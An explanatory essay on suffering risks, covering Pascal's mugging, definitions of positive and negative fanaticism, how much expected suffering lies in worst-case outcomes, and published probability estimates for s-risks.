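# Rare Worst-Case Suffering: When Concern for Unlikely Catastrophes Becomes Fanaticism

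## Suffering risks, expected value and the charge of fanaticism

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Most work on the long-term future concerns whether humanity survives. Researchers on s-risks ask how much suffering a surviving civilisation, or whatever replaces it, might contain, and some argue that preventing the worst of these futures should be a top priority for altruists. Part of their case is about scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* starts from the idea that future sentient beings might be astronomically numerous, and that cultural, evolutionary and technological forces could leave many of them with lives dominated by severe suffering. With numbers that large, even an unlikely catastrophe seems to outweigh a good deal of suffering that is certain and near.

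The same reasoning creates a problem because it applies at any probability. However small the chance, one can imagine a horror large enough to make up for it, and that horror then determines what one should do. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that this result is correct. Whether concern for s-risks amounts to fanaticism depends partly on how probable the bad futures are, and partly on which rule for weighing small probabilities is correct.

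### What counts as a suffering risk

The usual definitions come from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks from artificial intelligence. The essay argues against the tendency to picture only two endings for humanity, extinction or utopia. Survival does not guarantee utopia, and if humans or an AI system with the wrong goals settled space, they could produce suffering in "cosmically significant amounts".

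Writers differ over what the suffering in an s-risk must be large compared with. Some compare it with all the suffering in Earth's past. Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, instead compared it with the suffering that one should expect in the future. A prosperous civilisation of many trillions, with ordinary rates of illness and grief, might contain more suffering than Earth's entire past simply because of its size, and so meet the first test without necessarily meeting Daniel's.

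The probability of an s-risk also depends on how the term is defined. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *‘S-risks’*, considers it very likely that the future holds some suffering, and possibly vastly more than the past did. But many people use the term for outcomes worse than human extinction, which the organisation guesses are very improbable and much less likely than extinction itself. This is only a guess about a problem that, it thinks, fewer than 50 people in the world work on explicitly.

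Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an agential s-risk, someone wants to cause harm. Many past penal systems inflicted extraordinary cruelty as retribution, and a future regime with the same aim and far better technology could do so on an astronomical scale. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of some other aim. For example, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how people behave, and if those minds were sentient, many of them might suffer. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth endure hunger, disease and predation, and the same might be true on a great many planets. If human settlers carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would class the result as incidental, because humans would be responsible for it.

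Factory farming often appears in this literature as a precedent for incidental s-risks, since the animals' misery is a side effect of producing cheap meat. Baumann does not count it as an s-risk that has already come true, because the definition requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond the present level. He thinks natural s-risks are the least worrying kind because there is no sign of life elsewhere. He describes his examples as informed guesses, which together might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, since there may be many that nobody has yet imagined.

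### Expected value, and two stories about Pascal

The standard way to compare options under risk is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results; the sum is the option's expected value. Expected value theory ranks the option with the highest sum as best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the example of a game that costs one dollar and pays three if a fair coin lands heads, so that the player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind:

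(2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2

Half a dollar is more than nothing, so the player should play. Expected suffering is calculated the same way, with amounts of suffering in place of dollars, but the lowest sum is best.

Blaise Pascal made early use of this kind of reasoning in his seventeenth-century *Pensées*. Suppose a person can wager for or against God's existence. If God exists, the person who wagered for God gains an infinite reward; every other outcome has some finite value. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is infinity times *p*, plus something finite, so it is infinite for every *p* above zero. The expected value of wagering against God is finite. The argument therefore favours belief equally strongly whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion.

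Philosophers have raised many objections to Pascal's wager, and two of them concern the infinite reward. Some doubt that infinite value makes sense at all. Others point out that one could wager on many gods. If a rival god gives the same infinite reward for the opposite conduct, both wagers have infinite expected value, and comparing them no longer gives a reason to choose either.

Both objections are harder to use when the stakes are finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, showed this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) with a case of the same name. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the mathematician Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the result is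 a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The stranger's number has four arrows.

The number is finite, so we can't dismiss the problem as a confusion about infinity. Rival possibilities don't automatically cancel out either. The stranger might kill the people only if he does get the money, but unless that is exactly as likely as the threat, the tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every other consideration.

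Yudkowsky worried that under Solomonoff induction, a well-known way of assigning probabilities, the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. This mathematical form of Occam's razor bases a hypothesis's starting probability on the shortest computer program that describes it, and longer programs get lower probabilities. A program for 3↑↑↑↑3 is very short, so a threat that large need not start with a correspondingly small probability. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he presented the case as an unsolved problem, particularly for anyone who builds an AI that follows such a calculation literally.

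The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), replacing Yudkowsky's threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a magical reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, and puts the chance that he has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10<sup>−16</sup>. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a reward of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives the deal an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal objects that he has lately had doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

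(Earlier in the dialogue Pascal does trust the mugger less as the promised sum grows, and whether he should have gone on doing so is one of the disputed points among the many replies to the case.)

### Positive and negative fanaticism

Even everyday cases show the appeal of acting on small chances. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) begins with Kayla, who has a minor cough before her mother's birthday celebration, which her grandfather will attend. The cough is very probably from her seasonal allergies, but there is a small chance that it is COVID-19. Kayla stays at home. Her mother is deeply disappointed, and Kayla knows that she has most likely given up something important for nothing. Even so, her choice looks right, because infecting her grandfather with a deadly disease would be much worse than missing a party.

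Fanaticism is what one gets by extending Kayla's trade-off without limit. Russell defines two versions:

- **Positive fanaticism:** for any finite good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that *y* with probability *p* is better than *x* for sure.
- **Negative fanaticism:** for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* such that *x* for sure is better than *y* with probability *p*.

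Kayla's case fits the negative version, in which someone accepts a certain small loss to avoid a slight chance of a great one. Russell illustrates the positive version with Bostrom's earlier calculation about the people who might one day live across our supercluster of galaxies. On Bostrom's most conservative figure, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10<sup>24</sup> would be better than directly saving a hundred thousand lives. Anyone who acted on that would forgo saving a hundred thousand people for something that would almost certainly do no good.

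In both definitions *y* is chosen last. A fanatic claims that for any given certain loss and probability, some horror is large enough to outweigh the loss, not that one particular horror outweighs everything. Expected value theory implies this if there is no limit to how bad suffering can be. Given a certain loss *x* and a probability *p*, any *y* larger than *x* divided by *p* makes *p* times *y* larger than *x*, so the certain loss is the better option. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, for someone who ranks options by expected value, negative fanaticism holds exactly when there is no limit to how bad finite outcomes can be.

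Beckstead and Thomas call this "recklessness" rather than "fanaticism", because philosophers have used "fanaticism" for several related but distinct views. Bostrom first applied the word to infinite goods. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* explains that Bostrom's fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite good, however slim, to any certain finite good, which is the pattern of Pascal's wager. In the current sense, all the stakes are finite, as they are in the mugging. The word is also not only an insult. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, grants that preferring the tiny chance seems fanatical but argues that avoiding this preference leads to worse problems.

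Russell separates fanaticism into a claim about value, that some outcomes are immensely good or bad, and a claim about risk, that an absurdly small chance of such an outcome can justify a large sacrifice. A person can reject fanaticism by denying either claim. Russell also thinks it natural, though not logically inevitable, to accept or reject the positive and negative versions together. Someone might hold, for instance, that additional happiness eventually adds almost nothing to the value of the world, while additional agony is always just as bad as the agony before it. That person could reject positive fanaticism and still be committed to negative fanaticism, the version relevant to s-risks.

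### Three options

A numerical example makes the choice between rules easier to see. Suppose that an agent can take only one of three options.

| | What it does | Probability of making a difference | Suffering at stake | Expected suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Prevents suffering that would certainly occur | 1 | 100 units | 100 units |
| Option 2 | Removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> units | 1,000 units |
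| Option 3 | Removes a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of a far larger catastrophe | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> units | 10,000 units |

A unit is any fixed amount of suffering, and the example assumes that amounts add up, so a million units contain ten thousand times as much suffering as a hundred. It also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that options 2 and 3 remove the whole risk. The probability of making a difference therefore equals the probability that the catastrophe would otherwise happen. Outside such examples the two probabilities usually differ, since one person's effort may only slightly lower a large risk.

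If badness is proportional to the amount of suffering, expected value theory ranks option 3 above option 2 and option 2 above option 1, each by a factor of ten. Many people would choose option 2 over option 1, for much the same reason that Kayla stays at home. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is small, roughly that of ten heads in a row from a fair coin, but people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. The same people find option 3 absurd. A probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> is a little lower than that of 66 heads in a row, and an agent who chose option 3 would leave the other two harms in place for the sake of a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing.

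The example tests whether any defensible rule ranks option 2 above option 1 without also ranking option 3 above option 2. This question is narrower and more practical than whether negative fanaticism is true, which neither verdict on option 3 settles. Fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero, so a person could prefer option 3 to option 2 and still refuse to act on a chance of 10<sup>−40</sup>. A negative fanatic could also reject option 3, holding that 10<sup>24</sup> units is too few at those odds.

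The answer matters a good deal for s-risks. 80,000 Hours guesses that futures worse than extinction have a very low probability. "Very low" could mean something like option 2, in which case working to prevent them is ordinary prudence on a large scale, or it could mean something much closer to option 3.

Anyone who accepts option 2 but refuses option 3 needs a difference between them that justifies this, and the table contains only two. The probability in option 3 is lower by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, and the suffering at stake is greater by a factor of 10<sup>18</sup>. They therefore have to explain either at what point a probability becomes too low or why suffering should count for less once there is enough of it.

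## How much of expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes

Unlike options 2 and 3, real futures don't come with stated probabilities and amounts of suffering, so anyone who wants to reduce future suffering has to judge how the expected amount is spread across possible outcomes. Tail dominance is the claim that a small fraction of outcomes, the worst ones, accounts for most of it. This differs from fanaticism, although the two are easy to confuse because both draw attention to unlikely horrors. The worst hundredth of outcomes has, by definition, a probability of 1 in 100, ten times that of the catastrophe in option 2. Whether tail dominance also gives reason to focus on outcomes with odds closer to those in option 3 depends on how much of the expected suffering lies much deeper in the tail.

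### The extreme outcome dominance hypothesis

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann expresses the claim as a calculation of the share of expected suffering in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Every possible future has a probability and an amount of suffering. Baumann ranks the futures from worst to least bad, and the worst fraction α consists of those at the top whose probabilities add up to α. Their share is the sum of each one's suffering multiplied by its probability, divided by the expected suffering of all possible futures.

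Baumann's "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is that the worst fraction α of outcomes holds a large share of expected suffering even when α is small. He suggested testing whether the worst 1% of outcomes hold more than half of expected suffering, or whether the worst 5% hold more than 80%, but admitted that these cut-offs were arbitrary.

As a single summary he proposed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If S(α) is the share that the worst fraction α holds, the coefficient is

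G = 2 × ∫ S(α) dα − 1,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If every future contained the same amount of suffering, S(α) would equal α and G would be 0. If a sliver of outcomes held nearly everything, G would be close to 1. Baumann suggested counting 0.75 or more as dominance by extreme outcomes. For comparison, he gave estimates of between 0.61 and 0.68 for global income.

He then considered four common probability distributions. The bell curve, or normal distribution, arises when many independent influences add together. Extreme outcomes do not dominate it, and it may suit suffering poorly because it allows negative amounts. An exponential distribution, in which each further unit of suffering lowers the probability by the same factor, has a Gini coefficient of 1/2.

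Fatter tails appear when independent influences multiply. The result is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. Its Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the amount. This gives 0.52 for σ = 1 and 0.84 for σ = 2. In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance of exceeding an amount *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−*a*</sup>. A lower value of *a*, the Pareto index, means a fatter tail. The Gini coefficient is 1/(2*a* − 1) when *a* is greater than 1.

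Baumann thinks distributions unequal enough to support the hypothesis are not especially common but do occur. The most likely candidates are a lognormal with σ of 2 or more and a Pareto with an index close to 1.

### How deep the tail goes

Unlike the Gini coefficient, tail shares can distinguish a concern with 1-in-100 outcomes from one with 1-in-a-million outcomes. Both of Baumann's candidates have simple formulas for these shares.

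For a lognormal distribution, weighting each outcome by its suffering shifts the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations. The worst fraction α of outcomes begins *z* standard deviations above the middle of the original curve, where *z* is the standard normal quantile of 1 − α (about 2.33 for the worst 1% and 4.75 for the worst millionth). That point is only *z* − σ standard deviations above the middle of the shifted curve, so these outcomes account for a share Φ(σ − *z*) of expected suffering, where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a point.

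In a Pareto distribution with exponent *a*, the worst fraction α of outcomes begins at an amount of suffering proportional to α<sup>−1/*a*</sup>, and the average suffering in those outcomes is a fixed multiple of that amount. Multiplying this average by α, the probability of such an outcome, gives their contribution to expected suffering, which is a share of α<sup>1 − 1/*a*</sup> of the total.

| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst millionth |
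|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 | 5.6% | 0.0015% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 0.009% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 5 | almost 1 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Pareto, *a* = 2 | 0.33 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, *a* = 1.16 | 0.76 | 53% | 15% |

The lognormal with σ = 2 comfortably passes Baumann's Gini test but fails both of his tests on shares, since the worst 1% of outcomes account for 37% of expected suffering and the worst 5% for 64%. The Pareto with *a* = 1.16, the index behind the 80/20 rule, has a lower Gini coefficient than that lognormal, but its worst millionth of outcomes accounts for fifty times as large a share of expected suffering.

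With σ = 2, the worst 1% of outcomes deserves a great deal of attention, but almost none of this is because of one-in-a-million outcomes. The worst millionth accounts for only 0.3% of expected suffering. Raising σ to 2.5 increases the worst 1%'s share to 57%, past Baumann's halfway mark, while the worst millionth's share is still only about 1%. Tail dominance can therefore hold in full even when every probability that matters is within the range that people ordinarily insure against.

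With σ = 5, the case for concern about the worst outcomes rests mainly on one-in-a-million events. Because σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of suffering, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies suffering by about 7 when σ = 2 and by about 150 when σ = 5. Yet the worst 10<sup>−20</sup> of outcomes account for only about 0.001% of expected suffering under the lognormal with σ = 5, and about 0.17% under the Pareto with *a* = 1.16.

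Option 3 needs a fatter tail than either. A lognormal would need a σ of about 6.7, or a Pareto an index of about 0.94, to contain the catastrophes of both options 2 and 3 at their respective probabilities. With an index of 1.16, an outcome at the 10<sup>−20</sup> point would be about 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as bad as one at the 1-in-1,000 point, which would not be enough to make up for its lower probability.

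Fanaticism is a view about how to rank prospects, including imaginary ones, so it does not depend on any of these numbers. A negative fanatic can think that future suffering follows a thin-tailed bell curve. They would still pay a mugger who threatened enough suffering, but their own forecast would contain no very unlikely outcomes that dominate the expected total. Someone who rejects fanaticism can likewise accept tail dominance at σ = 2. Fanaticism affects how we should respond to tail dominance only when the tail is so fat that most of the expected suffering lies at probabilities the anti-fanatic refuses to act on.

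If the Pareto index is 1 or below and nothing caps the amount of suffering, expected suffering is infinite, so the share of it that lies in the worst outcomes is undefined. Wilkinson writes in *The unexpected value of the future* that if expected value theory failed in this way for every option available in practice, it could not compare an option even with an identical one.

### Wars, disasters and crimes

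Nobody has measured σ or *a* for future suffering, and both are free parameters in everything above. Baumann instead asked whether the worst cases dominate for other kinds of bad things, and used the answer as a starting point.

War gives the strongest support. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which Baumann cites, covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a fat-tailed distribution to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties. Their estimate corresponds to a Pareto index of about 0.67, and the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials in which they randomly deleted up to a tenth of those 331 conflicts. Taken literally, an index below 1 means that the average death toll is infinite. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they capped the distribution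 at the world's population, then 7.2 billion, which made the average finite. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, this estimated average was about twice the average in the historical record. Much of the gap comes from possible wars worse than any in the record.

Wars between states follow a similar pattern. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a power law to the 51 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The exponent of the probability density is 1.53, so the Pareto index is 0.53. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,900 battle deaths for the median interstate war in the same records and 16.6 million for the Second World War, over 2,000 times as many.

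Their explanation is that fighting tends to change by multiples from one year to the next. In their data on conflicts since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same proportion, except that very large civil wars tended to subside. Quantities that change this way can easily end up several orders of magnitude apart. Baumann expects future suffering to follow a lognormal distribution for much the same reason. He thinks the total may be a product of many factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and which values prevail.

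When the index is this low, the maximum matters more than the index. If we simply cut off a Pareto distribution with an index between 0.53 and 0.67 at some maximum, more than half of the expected total lies within a factor of ten of that maximum. For war, the maximum is the number of people alive, but nobody knows the maximum for future suffering.

The historical data also provide little evidence about wars larger than any yet fought. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* does not extend its power law to the whole of humanity, but doing so would imply that about one in 1,500 of the larger wars kills more than 7.2 billion people in battle. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of distribution to annual war deaths as a share of world population, again using the Correlates of War records, and arrived at astronomically low annual probabilities of extinction. There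 are no observations at that scale to test either extrapolation.

The share also depends on whether one counts individual attacks or whole wars. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports that deaths per violent event in the two countries' recent civil wars mostly have power-law exponents between 2.5 and 3.5, but that the statistical support for this is weaker than ideal. These exponents correspond to Pareto indexes of 1.5 to 2.5, at which the worst 1% of events would account for about 22% to 6% of deaths. Tail dominance therefore looks much less plausible in data on individual attacks than in data on whole wars.

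Natural disasters fall in between. RFF's *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, an article on research by Roger Cooke and Daan Nieboer, lists flood damage, crop losses and natural disasters as examples of fat tails. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*'s data on the costliest disasters, doubling a disaster's rank roughly halves its cost, so the second-worst costs about half as much as the worst. This implies a tail index close to 1, where each tenfold range of sizes contributes about equally to the total. The very largest disasters therefore matter a great deal, but the merely large ones are not negligible.

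Baumann thinks it makes sense to focus on severe disasters, but he notes that people pay little attention to the most extreme ones they can imagine, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. The case for focusing on the worst events is less clear for crime. A murder is far worse than a theft, but thefts are much more common, and he is unsure which does more harm in total. Police spend a significant part of their resources on the worst crimes, but by no means all.

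He concluded that common sense moderately supports focusing on worst cases. The casualty counts are better evidence for this than the habits of police forces and governments. People may neglect extreme earthquakes because they are physically almost impossible or because nobody has lived through one, and only the first would be a good reason.

### Final outcomes and world states

The shape of the distribution also depends on what counts as an outcome. An outcome could be the complete history of the future, including the exact amount of suffering it contains. Baumann doubts this is the most useful definition. Some histories contain vastly more suffering than others only because the universe is larger than expected or because we are living in a simulation, and these facts may be unrelated to anything people can influence.

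He preferred to compare world states at a particular point, such as when civilisation has settled into a lasting condition. A world state includes which values hold power, how much the main actors cooperate and how advanced their technology is. One then estimates how much suffering to expect from each state, given how little we know today. Each estimate averages over the possible sizes of the universe, so different sizes don't count as separate outcomes.

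The share of expected suffering in the worst outcomes can depend heavily on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the expected suffering of world states follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, and independent uncertainty about the size of the universe and similar matters multiplies it by another lognormal factor with σ = 4.6. The squares of the σs add when independent factors are multiplied, so final outcomes have a σ of about 5. The worst millionth of final outcomes then holds 60% of expected suffering, while the worst millionth of world states holds 0.3%, even though the beliefs and the total expected suffering are the same. If people can affect the world state but not the size of the universe, the 0.3% figure is the better guide to where their efforts should go.

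Baumann considers several reasons why future suffering might still be more concentrated in the tail than wars or disasters are. One is that most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so a few could be enormously worse. He replies that wars and crimes also differ in scale by many orders of magnitude, and that it is unclear whether the expected suffering of world states varies by more than, say, six orders of magnitude. Another reason is that researchers have described specific ways extreme suffering might arise, such as threats between powerful agents. But he considers it very unlikely that large-scale threats will materialise, and notes that people can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war.

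Baumann's figure of six orders of magnitude gives a rough estimate of σ, which depends on the range the figure covers. If it is the distance between the best thousandth and the worst thousandth of world states, σ is about 2.2, and the worst 1% holds 46% of expected suffering and the worst millionth 0.6%. If it is the distance between the best hundredth and the worst hundredth, σ is about 3.0, and the shares rise to 74% and 4%. Baumann offered six only as an example and did not attempt this calculation, so these results only illustrate what his remark could mean.

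DiGiovanni is more confident that worst cases deserve priority. On this view, steering the worst futures towards the median would prevent many times more suffering than steering the median future towards one with no suffering. For example, if suffering followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the 99th-percentile outcome would be about 105 times as bad as the median. One argument for prioritising worst cases is that familiar causes of suffering, such as poverty and congenital disease, may disappear anyway as technology improves. Another is that nobody seems to have settled space and filled it with sentient minds, so the universe could become far worse than it is. DiGiovanni also acknowledges reasons to think that s-risks are very improbable, including the lack of direct evidence and that most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering.

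Other considerations favour a more even spread. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting futures into two sharply different kinds of value, partly because different groups may end up dividing the future's resources between them. The argument is about value in general, but if no single group controls everything, then one cruel or careless group need not determine how much suffering the whole future contains. Present-day suffering does not clearly favour tail dominance either. Factory farming looks at first like a single dominant source, but Baumann doubts this once industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that humans harm by accident enter the count. (He grants that a few sources dominating the present is a different matter from a few scenarios dominating the future, although he expects the two to go together.)

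His final position was close to his starting one. He recommended spending a significant fraction of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes, and left the size of σ open.

### A fat tail can be broad

Even a large σ would not determine what to work on. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding argues that people too quickly infer from a fat-tailed distribution that "a few rare scenarios" account for most expected suffering. A fat tail can contain many different scenarios.

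His examples are income and wealth. By his figures, the top 1% of earners in the United States received about 6% of all income in 2019, and it took the top 20% to reach half. Wealth was more concentrated. In 2007 the richest 1% owned 35% and the next 4% owned another 27%, while the bottom 60% owned less than 5%. If future suffering were distributed like wealth, it would make sense to spend little effort on the mildest scenarios, but the worst 1% would still account for less than half of the total. That 1% could also include many different scenarios, just as the richest 1% of Americans are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries.

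Word frequencies are even more skewed. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English texts, "the" makes up about 7% of all words and "of" about 3.5%. Just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the text. That is a tiny proportion, but a programme to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not be narrow. Vinding therefore distinguishes relative from absolute narrowness. Tail dominance supports concentrating on a small percentage of scenarios, which may still be a large number. It gives much less support to working on only one or two.

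A broad strategy might even do better than one that targets the tail. With σ = 2, the worst 3% of outcomes holds about 55% of expected suffering. A programme confined to those outcomes would have to reduce suffering in them by more than about 1.8% to do more good than a programme that reduced suffering by 1% in every outcome. Vinding thinks a broad approach might well do better, because some measures help against many risks at once and because each area is likely to have a few easy opportunities. His main example is building a larger movement of people who care about reducing suffering. He claims to have shown only that broad strategies could prevent more suffering even if the tail is fat.

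Vinding's other argument is that the worst source of future suffering may be one that researchers now give little weight, or one that nobody has thought of. He compares betting everything on the scenario that currently looks worst to drawing one ticket out of a hundred and hoping that it is the longest. He suspects that most people underestimate the risk of choosing the wrong scenario, since overconfidence is common and people tend to reason as if their favourite hypothesis were certain. Baumann credits him with a similar point, that one can accept that extreme outcomes dominate expected suffering and still reject a wager on a particular scenario, because nobody can identify those outcomes well enough.

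DiGiovanni notes that targeted interventions on a few well-understood factors are less likely to backfire than attempts to change society as a whole, while broad interventions depend less on one particular model of how things will go wrong. DiGiovanni finds it unclear which consideration is stronger.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* adds that humanity could also prevent suffering on a vast scale, for instance by stopping alien civilisations from causing it, so the distribution of humanity's impact has a tail at each end. Lowering the risk of human extinction would make both outcomes more likely, because humanity must survive to cause or prevent such suffering. The essay argues for prioritising interventions that help at both ends, such as improving human values and cooperation. The case for the preventive tail is speculative because it depends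 on other civilisations existing within reach.

Finally, the worst outcomes may be the hardest to change. Baumann suggests that some scenarios may contain so much suffering because suffering is hard to prevent in them. In that case, tail dominance could be true and the best opportunities to reduce suffering could still lie elsewhere. If option 2 removed only 5% of the risk instead of all of it, it would prevent 50 units of expected suffering, half as many as option 1. DiGiovanni sees some reason for optimism because few people work on s-risks, so the easiest opportunities may still be available, and because averting a disaster may require fewer things to go right than building a utopia. *New book on s-risks* describes Baumann's later book, *Avoiding the Worst*, as concentrating on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable".

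## How probable the scenarios are and how far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the overall probability of an s-risk with a stated definition, period and method. The 1 in 1,000 figure in option 2 is only an illustration, and no writer on s-risks appears to defend a similar figure for s-risks as a whole. The literature does contain a few comparisons with human extinction and some numerical estimates for narrower questions.

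### Published estimates

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a probability of about 70% that if humans or their descendants colonise space, they will cause more suffering than they reduce. This was a personal judgement, made after he looked for ways colonisation might reduce suffering and found that most had a counterpart that would increase it. For example, a civilisation might send probes to help wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any such animals. Settlers, however, could bring animals that we already know can suffer.

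This estimate assumes that colonisation happens and covers small increases in suffering as well as astronomical ones, so it isn't the probability of an s-risk. It also leaves out happiness, which makes a great difference. In an online discussion of the claim, one reader gave a 99% chance that colonisation would raise suffering above today's level, but only a 1% chance that it would produce more suffering than happiness.

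Tomasik was unsure whether expansion from Earth would increase or reduce suffering, partly because aliens might settle the same region if humans did not. Suppose that colonisers with humane values would cause half a unit of suffering, and that aliens or a rogue AI would cause one unit. If Earth's expansion is equally likely to be led by humane colonisers or a rogue AI, the expected suffering is 0.75 units. Expansion then reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75%. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident about aliens, but other inputs would give a different answer.

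The remaining statements about s-risks in general are comparisons. None of the sources below gives a period.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2011, updated to 2019 | Space colonisation causes more suffering than it reduces, if it happens | About 70% | Personal judgement |
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI | Both depend on similar technologies |
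| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than human extinction | Judgement about mechanisms and precedents |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Outcomes worse than extinction | Very low, much lower than extinction | Guess |

Daniel and DiGiovanni may disagree less than they appear to in the table, because DiGiovanni's comparison covers only the worst s-risks. Daniel argues that someone who already worries about superintelligent AI need not assume any further technology to worry about s-risks, except artificial minds that can suffer, which most current views in the philosophy of mind allow in principle. He puts the burden of proof on people who worry about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

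Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, informally estimated the chance that an error leads an AI to maximise the opposite of human values at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Even the top of that range, 1 in 3,000, is below the probability in option 2. DiGiovanni describes a harmless precedent in which researchers at OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise them instead.

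One could try to turn the comparisons into numbers by starting from estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Aird (2020) collected dozens of these in a database with categories for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters, but none for s-risks. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at about 10%. James Fodor, responding to Ord, gave 0.05% for the coming century, though he considered only one way in which AI might cause it. If we arbitrarily assume that s-risks are a hundredth as likely as existential catastrophe from AI, their probability is 1 in 1,000 on Ord's figure and 1 in 200,000 on Fodor's.

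Estimates differ even more for engineered pandemics. Ord gave about 3% for existential catastrophe over a century and Fodor 0.0002% for extinction, and the slight difference between those outcomes hardly explains a factor of 15,000. Estimates are closer for asteroids, which astronomers can count and track. Ord's figure is one in a million, and Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's is 1.3 in a million. Physical evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since their estimates for supervolcanoes differ by a factor of about 300. Aird warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it looks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose guesses are in the database, said of his own numbers that "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

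Recent surveys have not filled the gap. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 attendees at a meeting of AI safety leaders was a 25% probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The survey question did not separate futures full of suffering from futures without any, and people who attend such meetings are probably more worried than experts in general.

### Reasons to think the probability is not negligible

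The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that we cannot calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, but that it would be unreasonable to treat it as low enough to neglect. It gives three reasons: an s-risk could come about in many ways, the mechanisms are familiar, and technology and population are growing.

The argument from many routes is that an s-risk could come from animal farming on a cosmic scale, permanent tyranny, the mistreatment of digital minds or something nobody has thought of, and that avoiding s-risks means avoiding all of these. If five independent routes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an s-risk, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 200.

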